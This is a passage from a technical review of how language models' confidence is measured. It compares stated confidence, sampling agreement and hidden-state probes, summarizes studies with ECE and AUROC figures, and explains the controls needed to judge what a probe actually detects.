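The calibration term squares the gaps that ECE measures, which gives 0.01 for score 2. Resolution is the average squared distance between each bin's share correct and the overall share, here 0.2² = 0.04. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share correct, and is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The total is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.18. (Forecasters call the calibration term "reliability", but it has nothing to do with whether a measure is repeatable.)

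In the audit, the three measures had almost the same ECE over all the available test questions: 0.036 for verbalized confidence, 0.037 for the probe and 0.043 for sampling. This falsified the predicted ranking. But the measures were available for different questions, so Ghosh and colleagues also compared them on the 842 questions that had all three:

| Measure | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
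| Verbalized confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The models got 28% of these questions right, so always predicting 0.28 would give a Brier score of 0.202. Verbalized confidence improved on that baseline the least, although it had the best ECE. After calibration it stayed close to the average success rate, and in nine of the ten cells it never rose above 0.5. Sampling had twice the resolution of verbalized confidence but the worst ECE, perhaps because ten samples give a coarse score.

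The resolution figures may be too high for all three measures, because calibrating within cells adds information about each cell's difficulty to the scores. If half the questions came from cells with 10% accuracy and half from cells with 46%, a score that reported only the cell's accuracy would have a resolution of 0.032, the same as verbalized confidence. This effect less easily explains why the other two measures had higher resolution, because all three were calibrated within the same cells.

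*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) found a similar order with questions in English and Chinese. Across eight combinations of model and language, the AUROC for predicting failure was 0.73 to 0.81 for the entropy of sampled answers, 0.58 to 0.72 for a hidden-state probe, and 0.50 to 0.59 for verbalized confidence.

The ranking of the measures can depend on the metric, though. When Ding compared measures on 50 graduate-level science questions, agreement between samples had the highest correlation with correctness, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for verbalized confidence. Verbalized confidence worked better for deciding which questions to refuse, across a range of refusal rates. With so few questions, either difference could be due to chance.

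A good AUROC and a good ECE together don't show that a confidence score depends on the answer. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each. A score based only on the question's difficulty had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, even though it gave right and wrong answers to the same question equal confidence. They also tested ten real confidence measures, including two kinds of probe, on 11 models. Most measures gave stable scores when the wording changed but were poor at distinguishing answers with different meanings.

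### Depth and the words in the question

Ghosh and colleagues also asked how early in the network a probe can predict whether sampled answers will vary. They trained probes at 21 depths and defined the onset as the first depth at which the AUROC reached 0.65 and did not fall below it at the next depth. The average onset was about 7% of the way through the layers for recall and 28% for reasoning.

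This result comes from a finer follow-up test, which the researchers designed after seeing the results of the registered one. The registered test used only five depths and found a smaller difference of 13.6 percentage points. It met its pass criterion, but the onsets could take only three values, and a stricter test gave a p-value of 0.052. The follow-up found a difference of 21.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.7 to 33.1.

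The gap also depends heavily on one question set, GSM8K, and shrinks to 12.6 points without it. Onsets for GSM8K ranged from 30% to 60%, while those for the harder MATH problems were 5% or 15%, much like those for recall. Larger models did not have clearly earlier onsets, contrary to the other half of the hypothesis.

An onset at 5% means that the probe works after only one or two layers. To test whether the network had computed anything relevant by then, the researchers trained a classifier on how often each word appears in the question, giving more weight to words that few other questions contain. It had no access to the model. In 9 of the 11 recall cells, this classifier predicted the agreement labels at least as well as the probe did at its onset. For the 7B instruction-tuned model on obscure PopQA questions, the word classifier's AUROC was 0.79 and the probe's was 0.70.

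The researchers kept a recall cell only if a probe at some depth beat the word classifier, so the best probe in later layers was bound to win in all 11 cells. Its average AUROC was 0.88, against 0.81 for the word classifier. Choosing the best of 21 depths on about 100 questions also favours the probe. The later layers may well contain additional information about how much the answers will vary, but these figures probably overstate how much.

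With 100 questions, an AUROC of 0.8 has a margin of error of roughly 0.09, so many of the differences within single cells could be due to chance. The researchers had planned 2,000 questions per cell. The 842 matched questions also came from only ten of the 30 cells, and all the models belong to one family and have at most 7 billion parameters.

### What a low correlation can mean

When two measures of confidence barely correlate, it is tempting to conclude that they measure different things. Suppose the correlation is 0.30. At least three situations could produce it:

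- The measures are both perfect, but capture two different constructs that correlate at 0.30.
- They capture the same construct, but one is so noisy that its reliability is only 0.09. The highest correlation it can have with a perfect measure is √0.09 = 0.30.
- They are probes that perfectly reproduce two training labels, such as agreement and correctness, which correlate at 0.30.

Mixtures are possible too. Two constructs that correlate at 0.60, each measured with a reliability of 0.50, also give 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30.

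If a model's stated confidence is always too high but still puts questions in the right order, the overconfidence doesn't change its rank correlation with another measure. But poor calibration can lower a correlation when researchers pool models or question sets whose scales are off by different amounts. It can also make two measures disagree about many answers when researchers apply the same cut-off to both.

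The instability of verbalized confidence must partly explain the correlation of 0.086 in the audit. If we treat the correlations between formats as a rough guide to reliability and take a value of 0.2, the highest possible correlation with a perfect measure is about 0.45. Correcting for this raises 0.086 only to 0.19, which suggests that noise isn't the whole explanation. However, the correction assumes that the three formats measure the same construct, which is one of the things in doubt.

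The probe was trained to predict agreement among sampled answers, while the model was prompted to state how likely its answer was to be correct. A model that always gives the same wrong answer but has some doubt about it should therefore get a high probe score and state low confidence.

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with linear probes trained on correctness. For GPT-J, the probe's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from BoolQ was 62.5%, against 61.8% for the model's answers. The gaps were larger on science questions from SciQ (88.6% against 84.1%) and true-or-false statements from CREAK (71.0% against 50.4%). Some researchers had taken such gaps as a sign that models "lie", because the hidden states seemed to contain a truth that the output contradicted.

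Liu and colleagues compared the confidence of the probe and the model when the two disagreed. They called a case "deception" if both were confident and the probe was right, without claiming that the model intended to deceive. These cases were rare on BoolQ and SciQ. More often, the model was confidently wrong while the probe was unsure, which they called "confabulation" (a third meaning for that word), or each did better on different questions. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers. Averaging the two sets of probabilities beat the probe alone in four of six tests, so the model's output contained information that the probe missed.

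CREAK had more deception-like cases, but the probe also made many confident errors there. The model's own answers to CREAK questions were no better than chance, and Liu and colleagues thought a better prompt would probably change the results.

The probes also had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL itself on labelled answers, it beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. A gap between a trained probe and a model prompted without examples is therefore weak evidence that the model contains information it doesn't use in its answers.

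### Sampling against a correctness-trained probe

The comparison by Phillips and colleagues in March 2026 allows a cleaner check on the effect of labels, because their agreement-trained and correctness-trained probes used the same questions, type of classifier and token position. These are the AUROCs for detecting wrong answers on TriviaQA. The combined score uses sampling and the correctness-trained probe, and the last column gives the rank correlation between those two:

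| Model | Sampling | Agreement-trained probe | Correctness-trained probe | Combined | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Training the probe on correctness instead of agreement raised its AUROC by 0.11 for Qwen and 0.09 for Llama, but made almost no difference for Gemma. The label therefore explains only part of the disagreement between sampling and the correctness-trained probe. For Llama, the agreement-trained probe did much worse than the sampling that supplied its labels. It read the hidden state before the model answered, and evidently couldn't recover all the information in ten samples.

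Two measures with equal AUROCs aren't necessarily interchangeable. For Gemma, sampling and the correctness-trained probe both scored 0.75, but their correlation was the lowest of the four, so they must have ranked many questions differently. Combining them did slightly better than either alone.

Noise in the entropies is another possible explanation. Ten samples are too few to distinguish a model that would give a different answer once in 50 tries from one that never would. Many right and wrong answers therefore tie at zero entropy, which lowers the rank correlation. More samples would break some of these ties. If the probe still ranked Qwen's wrong answers as riskier than its right ones when all 100 samples agreed, noise would be a much less likely explanation.

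For Llama and Ministral, the combined score did worse than sampling alone, possibly because of how the researchers chose the weights. They used questions the probe had already been trained on, so the probe probably looked more accurate than it was and got too much weight. The test sets were also small, so the result could be due to chance.

### Errors that a probe detects and stated confidence misses

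In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (August 2026), Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk reported a larger disagreement. They generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the model's answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, for example by adding two numbers instead of multiplying them. The model then had to continue from the wrong value. They tested four models from the Qwen and Llama families, one with its reasoning mode both on and off.

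A linear probe distinguished altered from unaltered problems with an AUROC above 0.98 in every case. It still scored above 0.91 on a type of error left out of its training, so it had not merely memorised the signs of each type. The models almost never expressed doubt unprompted. When asked for a confidence score, they mostly gave scores at the two ends of the scale, and the error rates at those ends were indistinguishable.

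Goel and colleagues describe this as "knowing but not saying". But the same probe predicted whether the inserted error would spoil the final answer at roughly chance level, with an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.53. It had learned to detect a wrong number in the prompt, which is different from measuring confidence in the final answer. A model could represent the inconsistency and still recover from it, or make an unrelated mistake later. The difference in labels therefore explains much of the gap between the probe and stated confidence, regardless of how good the confidence scores were.

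This result also depends on how Goel and colleagues defined failure. They counted a failure only if the model was wrong with the inserted error and right without it. The models solved fewer than a third of the unaltered problems, so many wrong final answers didn't count as failures. The inserted errors also lowered most models' accuracy by only a few points. The AUROCs near 0.5 are therefore based on relatively few failures, and don't show how well the probe would predict wrong answers in general.

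The poor quality of the stated confidence is a separate finding. If a score takes only two values and the error rate is the same at both, it can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and recalibration can't fix that.

### Equal ranking, different calibration

In forecasting, a probe and stated confidence were much closer in how well they separated correct from incorrect answers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events, such as where a court hearing would take place. The probe combined hidden states from across the model's reasoning and learned to predict whether the forecast would prove correct. On 3,020 forecasts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.756, against 0.758 for the model's stated probability. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093 for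 stated confidence.

Poor calibration is the simplest explanation. Forecasts with a stated probability of 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 were right 44% of the time. Replacing 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44 would remove these gaps without changing the order of the forecasts or the AUROC. The probe had in effect already received this correction, because it was trained on labelled outcomes and so had information about the model's success rate that stated confidence lacked.

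Sarfati and colleagues did correct stated confidence in a separate experiment on competition mathematics. For a model trained to state calibrated confidence, the corrected stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143. The probe still ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.93 against 0.87 for the best alternative, which used token probabilities. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) similarly found that a probe had the lowest ECE of six measures before recalibration, but measures based on the model's output generally had lower ECEs afterwards.

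Two measures with equal AUROCs could still produce different rankings, as they did for Gemma. But Sarfati and colleagues have other evidence that their two measures are related. They removed a real news article from the prompt or added a misleading one, 1,792 times in all, and recorded how a similar probe's score and the stated probability changed. The sizes of the changes correlated at 0.57, and the two moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. Because each comparison used the same question before and after the change, fixed differences between questions can't explain this agreement.

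The results for two other models were less consistent. In GLM-4.7-Flash, the AUROC was 0.77 for the probe and 0.67 for stated confidence. In GLM-4.5-Air, it was 0.78 and 0.69. Some of these probes could use an answer or probability that the model had already written during its reasoning. After the researchers removed these cases, the probe's lead remained clear for GLM-4.5-Air, but the confidence interval for its lead in GLM-4.7-Flash included zero. Recalibration alone can't close a gap in AUROC, so at least for GLM-4.5-Air, stated confidence must be noisier than the probe or partly measure something else. The forecasting model was told in its prompt that a Brier-type rule would score its stated probabilities, which may be one reason they ranked its forecasts so well.

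### The same comparison in seven languages

In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (November 2026) compared four measures of confidence across 23 model versions from five families, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Their "internal" measure was the probability that the model gave to the letter of its chosen option, so the study had no hidden-state probe. The other measures were agreement among ten samples, a stated percentage and a verbal hedge such as "possibly". To turn hedges into numbers, they asked native speakers how likely each phrase made an answer seem.

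Letter probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by sampling, hedges and percentages. Some stated percentages were below 25% even though the questions had four options, so the model rated its chosen answer as less likely to be correct than a random guess.

The order changed when Terranova and colleagues removed the options and let five of the models answer freely. Hedges then had an ECE of 0.49 and token probabilities 0.54. Neither ranked answers well, with AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.55. The token measure had also changed, from the probability of the single letter that stood for the answer to the average probability of all the words in the answer, which depends partly on how predictable the phrasing is. A "different constructs" explanation is convincing here because the two token measures capture different things despite sharing a name.

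Asking for confidence also made the letter probabilities less well calibrated. Their average ECE was 0.11 under a plain prompt and 0.28 when the prompt included examples of hedged answers and asked for a hedge. Researchers who collect both measures with one prompt may therefore get different results from those who collect them separately.

Instruction tuning made letter probabilities and sampling better at separating right from wrong answers but worse calibrated, while it improved the calibration of the stated confidence measures. Calibration was also generally best in English, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A pooled comparison could therefore favour one measure because of which models and languages it includes.

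### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Comparing two confidence measures with a third variable can help show what each one measures, which the correlation between them can't show alone. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) used the model's later decision whether to stand by its answer as the third variable. The model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, it saw its answer again and chose either to send it to an imaginary user or to say "I don't know". The confidence prompt did not mention this second step.

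Kumaran tested each of four models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Token probabilities predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence stated on a scale of ten labelled classes. Stated confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 AUROC. Token probabilities did not consistently predict one better than the other.

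This gap could arise even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of whether the answer is right. If a model withheld every answer below a certain level of stated confidence, that confidence would predict the decision almost perfectly but correctness only weakly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. The remainder was close to chance at predicting correctness but still predicted the decision. In the Gemma models, the hidden-state directions for the decision and for correctness were also nearly at right angles.

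These results support the explanation that stated confidence and token probabilities measure partly different constructs. The part of stated confidence that token probabilities don't capture could be a readiness to commit to an answer, as Kumaran argues, or an error in the model's estimate that affects both its rating and its decision. A shared method could also raise the correlation between the rating and the decision, since both are replies to a prompt about the model's own answer. A stronger test would use a different measure of commitment, such as whether the model changes its answer when a user objects.

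In the audit of the smaller Qwen2.5 models, by contrast, the stated number had almost no relation to the choice to answer or pass. Crowding at the top of the scale may explain the difference. One of Kumaran's combinations had the same problem, with more than 98% of the numerical ratings at exactly 100, and he left it out of the analysis of numerical confidence.

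## Controls for question difficulty, wording and output confidence

Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict, then examined the remainder. Researchers can apply the same approach to a probe by measuring how well a simpler predictor, without access to the signal the probe is supposed to detect, predicts the same labels. This predictor might use only the words of the question or only the model's output probabilities. Only the probe's accuracy above this baseline can count as evidence that it detects the signal.

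The excess can be a simple difference between two AUROCs, or it can be the improvement from adding the probe's score to what the simpler reader already has. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, used the improvement:

gain = AUROC(S + H) − AUROC(S)

Here H is the score of a hidden-state probe trained on correctness. S combines everything else available when the model answers, including the prompt, the answer's text, token probabilities and agreement among samples. The models had to recall the identifiers of security flaws and attack techniques, where an error meant inventing an identifier, or answer multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity:

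| Model and task | S alone | H alone | S and H together | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

On identifiers, the hidden states add almost nothing to the baseline, which already scores 0.989, so no probe could have added more than 0.011. Reported alone, the probe's score of 0.944 would make the hidden states look very informative. On Qwen's multiple-choice questions, the probe beats the baseline by only 0.009, but combining the two gains 0.029, evidently because they make different mistakes.

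A weak baseline can also make a probe look better than it is. The baseline for Llama's multiple-choice questions used the text of the chosen option but not the explanation Llama usually wrote with it. Adding the full response raised the baseline to 0.769 and cut the probe's gain over it from 0.060 to 0.039.

### Control tasks

The best-known control for probes addresses a different problem, in which the probe learns the labels by itself and the hidden states contribute little. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus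 accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, which used random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about the hidden states.

Control tasks test how much a probe can memorise, but not whether it detects the intended property or only a correlate of it. Suppose a probe trained on agreement labels has only learned to recognise yes-or-no questions. It would fail on random labels and so look highly selective, but it wouldn't be measuring uncertainty.

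The random-label control is also a limited test of memorising. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on random labels fell sharply when the probes read a model with random weights, so the control score depends on the hidden states as well as the probe's capacity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a lookup table with no trained parameters could solve the task.

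Researchers can adapt control tasks to test for a particular nuisance variable. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict success from states at different positions in a model's reasoning. Success rates varied by position, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but broke the link between labels and individual questions. Probes trained on the real labels outperformed those trained on shuffled labels by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other, so they detected more than position. A similar control for agreement labels would shuffle them among questions of the same form, such as all the yes-or-no questions.

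### What the wording gives away

A more direct control is to train a classifier on the question's text. *FactCheckmate* (2024) did this for a probe that predicted hallucinations with over 70% accuracy before they appeared. Classifiers that saw only the questions scored close to 50%. This shows that those classifiers couldn't detect difficulty from the text, perhaps because the spelling of a name doesn't reveal how obscure it is. It doesn't establish the study's stronger conclusion that question difficulty did not contribute to the probe's accuracy.

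In other studies, text alone was a better predictor of the labels. In the audit by Ghosh and colleagues, a word-frequency classifier usually matched the early-layer probes on recall questions. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorted questions into six levels of mental demand. Its probes identified the level 90% of the time, against 17% for guessing, but a word-frequency classifier reached 73%. The probes' advantage was therefore 17 percentage points over the classifier, compared with 73 over guessing. In one evaluation in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a simple rule based on length outscored two kinds of probe in all 20 runs.

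A probe trained on correctness can also succeed by detecting dates, such as a mention of 2025. Many question sets mix easy questions about older events, which the model gets right, with questions about events after its training cutoff (the date when its training text ends), which it gets wrong. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, built a set of 784 questions to separate date from correctness. It includes 153 obscure questions about events before the cutoff, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. Qwen3-1.7B answered 62% of the well-known older questions correctly, 33% of the obscure ones and 20% of those about events after the cutoff.

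Kazei compared a probe on the last prompt token with four classifiers that had no access to the hidden states. One used the words of the question, and another used measured features such as its length and any year it mentioned. A third added the subject area, and the fourth also added a label for the question's expected difficulty. Kazei credited the probe only with its lead over the best of the four.

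On Qwen3-1.7B, that lead was 2.4 points of accuracy for correctness and 3.0 points among questions from before the cutoff, but the probe was 2.5 points worse among the obscure ones. All three differences are within the variation between test folds. The same model's hidden states were more informative about whether it would refuse or give a wrong answer, with a lead of 7.4 points, or 9.6 among questions from after the cutoff. Refusal is the model's own behaviour, so it is reasonable to expect a sign of it just before the answer starts.

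Someone who had tested only Qwen might conclude that correctness probes read nothing but the prompt. Llama 3.2 3B gave a very different result on balanced samples from two standard question sets:

| Model | Lead on PopQA | Lead on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 points | 9.6 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 points | 21.3 points |

Size doesn't explain the gap, because the larger Qwen3-4B had a lead of only 5.8 points on PopQA. Refusals alone don't explain it either, because the leads were still 20.8 and 17.7 points after Kazei removed them. Llama had refused 63% of the PopQA questions, and Kazei had first counted refusals as incorrect. The Llama probe also kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common label when Kazei tested it on a question set it wasn't trained on. Kazei suggests that the gap comes from a stage of Llama's training that taught the model to refuse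 questions it tended to get confidently wrong, but did not test this.

These leads may be slightly too high, because the probe was the best of 29 layers and the baseline was the best of only four classifiers. Small leads, such as Qwen's on correctness, are most affected. A small Qwen model also graded the answers, including Llama's.

### Another model's hidden states

A lead over a text classifier still doesn't show that a probe detects anything specific to the model. The hidden states may encode that a person is obscure, which a word count can't reveal but any well-read model would know. Another language model's hidden states are therefore a stronger control. Kadavath and colleagues had each of two models predict the other's successes, and Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, developed the idea into a full experiment:

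1. A target model answers a set of questions, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong.
2. The target and several other models read the same questions, without the answers, and the researchers record each one's hidden state at the last token.
3. They train one probe on the target's hidden states and one on each other model's. All the probes predict whether the target answered correctly.
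4. They subtract the best AUROC among the other models from the AUROC of the target's own probe, and call the result the premium gap.

The main comparison used Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each in turn as the target. On the full test sets, access to the target's own hidden states gave no advantage for mathematics, and for factual questions it gave a small advantage only for Gemma. Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best at predicting the other models' successes, so its advantage may only mean that it represents questions well.

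But results on the full test sets could hide real self-knowledge, because any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics questions. If models A and B have the same outcome on 80 of 100 questions, a probe that perfectly predicts whether B will succeed is also right about A on those 80, even if it uses no information specific to A.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions where one model was right and the other wrong, without retraining the probes on this subset. On the other 20 questions in the example, A is right exactly when B is wrong. A probe trained only on those questions could predict A perfectly without any access to A, by detecting B's success and reversing it. Training on the full set prevents this because the two models mostly succeed on the same questions.

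On the questions where the models differed, the target's own probe did better than the competing probes for all three models on all three factual question sets, but only by about 5%. When the analysis was extended to include the larger Qwen-3-32B, the AUROC gains averaged over layers were between 0.015 and 0.034 for the original three models, or 3% to 7% of the distance between the best competing probe and a perfect score. These figures imply that the target's own probes had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.58. Even at the best layer, they stayed below 0.60. The advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew with depth, as expected if it came from the model's attempt to retrieve a fact.

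In mathematics, a model's own probe again had no advantage, and on GSM1K, one of the two question sets, the other models' probes were generally better. Each pair of models differed on only 142 to 216 GSM1K questions, so the size of the gap between the probes is uncertain.

Because the probes were not retrained, any information in B's hidden states about B's success makes B's probe perform worse on this subset. The premium gap could therefore come from information in A's hidden states about A, in B's about B, or both. In each case, the gap is evidence that some hidden states carry information specific to their model, because neither probe should have had an advantage if both had detected only a shared kind of difficulty. Ashuach and colleagues also considered whether these questions are just harder and more unusual, but argue that this should have harmed all the probes equally.

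Much of what the probes detected on the full sets was evidently not specific to the model. In another test, the researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, gave the target model only those, and trained probes to predict whether it had answered the original question correctly. On the three factual sets, these probes kept 54%, 74% and 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance. The model's familiarity with the things a question mentions therefore seems to account for much of the signal. On GSM1K, a set of school arithmetic problems, these probes did no better than chance.

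### Two answers to the same question

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question removes differences in difficulty. Kirin (2026) made this comparison in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, using Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. The probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles, using only cases where the model had not yet stated an answer. It predicted success with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.52 for token confidence. On a second, harder set, a baseline of token confidence and simple facts about the question predicted about as well as the probe. Adding hidden states to this baseline raised its AUROC by roughly 0.05, but the true gain could be zero.

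Difficulty did not fully explain the probe's performance, though. When the model had produced both a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. Because the question was the same, the probe must have detected something in how the reasoning began. The hidden states may not have been necessary for this, since a language model that Kirin trained on the text of the same 48 tokens did about as well.

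Controlling for difficulty by comparing answers to the same question won't work for a probe that reads only the question. It also doesn't suit agreement-trained probes, because their labels describe questions rather than answers. For those probes, researchers have to control for difficulty by comparing different questions, which is less reliable.

### Removing output confidence

The model's output probabilities are another simple reader. If a probe only repeats what they already show, it adds nothing for a user who can see them. Partial correlation measures what remains after removing this overlap. With one control variable, the formula is

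r(S, L | C) = (r_SL − r_SC × r_LC) / √((1 − r_SC²)(1 − r_LC²))

Here S is the probe's score, L is the outcome it should predict, and C is the control. In a partial rank correlation, each r is a correlation between ranks. Suppose the score correlates 0.50 with error, and both correlate 0.60 with low output confidence. The partial correlation is (0.50 − 0.36)/0.64 = 0.22. If the score had correlated only 0.36 with error, the partial correlation would be 0, because output confidence would account for the whole relation between score and error.

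In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) applied this method to models reading Wikipedia text. At each token, the probe predicted the model's loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The study controlled for output confidence, defined as the highest probability the model gave to any token, and for the overall size of the hidden state. To control for both, Carmichael ranked all the variables, used linear regression to remove the part of each that the controls predicted, and correlated what was left.

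The controls reduced the correlation between probe and loss from 0.514 to 0.289 in the small model GPT-2. Across 14 models from six families, they removed an average of 60.3% of the correlation (range 43.8% to 75.8%). Nearly all of the reduction came from controlling for output confidence. Controlling for the size of the hidden state alone left GPT-2's correlation at 0.514.

The reduced correlations may still partly reflect output confidence, because the highest probability is an incomplete summary of the output. When Carmichael added the entropy of the next-token probabilities as a control, the correlation fell further, to 0.211 for GPT-2 and to 0.103 (from 0.240) for Qwen 2.5 7B. Qwen's raw correlation was 0.650, so the three controls together removed 84% of it.

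Part of this overlap comes from using the loss as the outcome, because the loss equals −ln of the output confidence whenever the model's most probable token is the one that comes next. A probe trained on whether an answer is true, or on semantic entropy, could overlap with output confidence more or less than this one did, so the 60% figure cannot be assumed to hold for such probes.

The training labels may also have made the evaluation circular. Carmichael used a regression to predict each token's loss from the same two controls, and labelled the token 1 if its loss was higher than predicted. Both the labels and the evaluation therefore controlled for output confidence. If the regression fitted badly, its errors might form a pattern that a probe could learn easily, and the partial correlation would be positive without any independent signal.

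Six tests addressed this risk:

- Fitting the regression on separate documents changed the results for four models by at most 0.017.
- Simple statistics of the hidden state, such as the share of active entries, had partial correlations between −0.11 and 0 on GPT-2.
- The same procedure found almost nothing in Llama 3.2 3B, where the partial correlation was 0.091.
- It also failed for Qwen 2.5 7B when the training text came from ordinary web pages.
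- Untrained probes with random weights scored near zero.
- Probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.014 on GPT-2, compared with 0.292 for the real probe.

The tests make it unlikely that the labels alone created the result, because the same method would then have worked everywhere. They can't show that the remaining signal is useful, and its practical value looks small. When the probe and output confidence each flagged 20% of GPT-2's tokens, 14.9% of all errors (tokens with a loss above the median) were caught only by the probe. Random flagging in place of the probe would have caught 13.0%. On confident falsehoods from TruthfulQA, probes trained in this way had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.57 in three models.

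### Recall or truth

Controls can also suggest what a probe detects instead of correctness. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject of a question. A model asked to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" may answer "Chicago" because the two names often appear together in its training data. The answer is wrong, but the model recalls it much as it would a fact. When the model has no information about the person, it has nothing to recall and produces a plausible city.

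The researchers separated these errors by blocking the model's attention to the subject's name and measuring how much the probabilities for the model's answer changed. An error counted as "associated" with the subject if they changed by more than the average for correct answers, and as "unassociated" otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B answered 12,293 prompts and made 8,787 errors, of which 16% were associated.

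They then trained separate detectors to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA:

| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Popularity here means monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Without any access to the model, it detects unassociated errors almost as well as the probe, trailing by only 0.06, so most of the probe's 0.93 could reflect familiarity with the subject. The simpler detectors fail on associated errors. The probe also performs worst on these, but its lead over popularity is larger, at 0.21.

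The results support the claim that these hidden states mainly reflect recall, but an AUROC of 0.69 is too high to conclude that they contain nothing about truth. The probe on Mistral reached 0.63. The correctness-trained probes in *Too Consistent to Detect* did better still on repeated errors, a similar but not identical group. The labelling method also explains part of the resemblance between associated errors and correct answers, because it selects errors that depend heavily on the subject. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for their attention results, and point out that changing the hidden states themselves gave the same pattern.

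It is especially plausible that agreement-trained probes detect recall rather than uncertainty. The study found that the model's next-token probabilities had low entropy when it recalled an answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. Repeated samples would then tend to agree, so both right and wrong recalled answers would be labelled certain.

### When a control removes the construct

Like adjusting for answer length, these controls may remove some of the uncertainty a probe is meant to measure. The problem is greatest for output confidence, because an uncertain model should spread its output probabilities over several answers.

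Carmichael's method would penalise even a perfect measure. Suppose a probe measures uncertainty without error and correlates 0.50 with mistakes. Low output confidence correlates 0.90 with uncertainty, and relates to mistakes only through it, so it correlates 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45 with them. The partial correlation is

(0.50 − 0.90 × 0.45) / √(0.19 × 0.7975) = 0.24

The control removed about half the correlation even for a perfect measure of the construct, so a fall of 60% is not evidence that a probe fails to measure uncertainty. The fall does show that much of what the probe detects is also visible in the output.

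The objection is weaker for difficulty, because difficulty causes uncertainty rather than expressing it. Two models can differ in how sure they are about the same question, and a measure of one model's uncertainty should reflect that difference. But comparing a probe with another model's hidden states controls for more than difficulty, because it also removes uncertainty that the models share. If two models are unsure about an obscure politician because neither has learned the facts, both are uncertain, yet either one's hidden states may predict the uncertainty of both. The lack of a premium gap in mathematics is therefore compatible with models representing their own uncertainty, as long as they tend to be unsure about the same problems.

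Whether a probe needs a control depends on what the researcher claims for it:

| Claim | Control needed |
|---|---|
| High scores go with more errors | None, but the test needs accurately marked answers |
| The probe improves on information already available | Output confidence, text and any samples, combined in one baseline |
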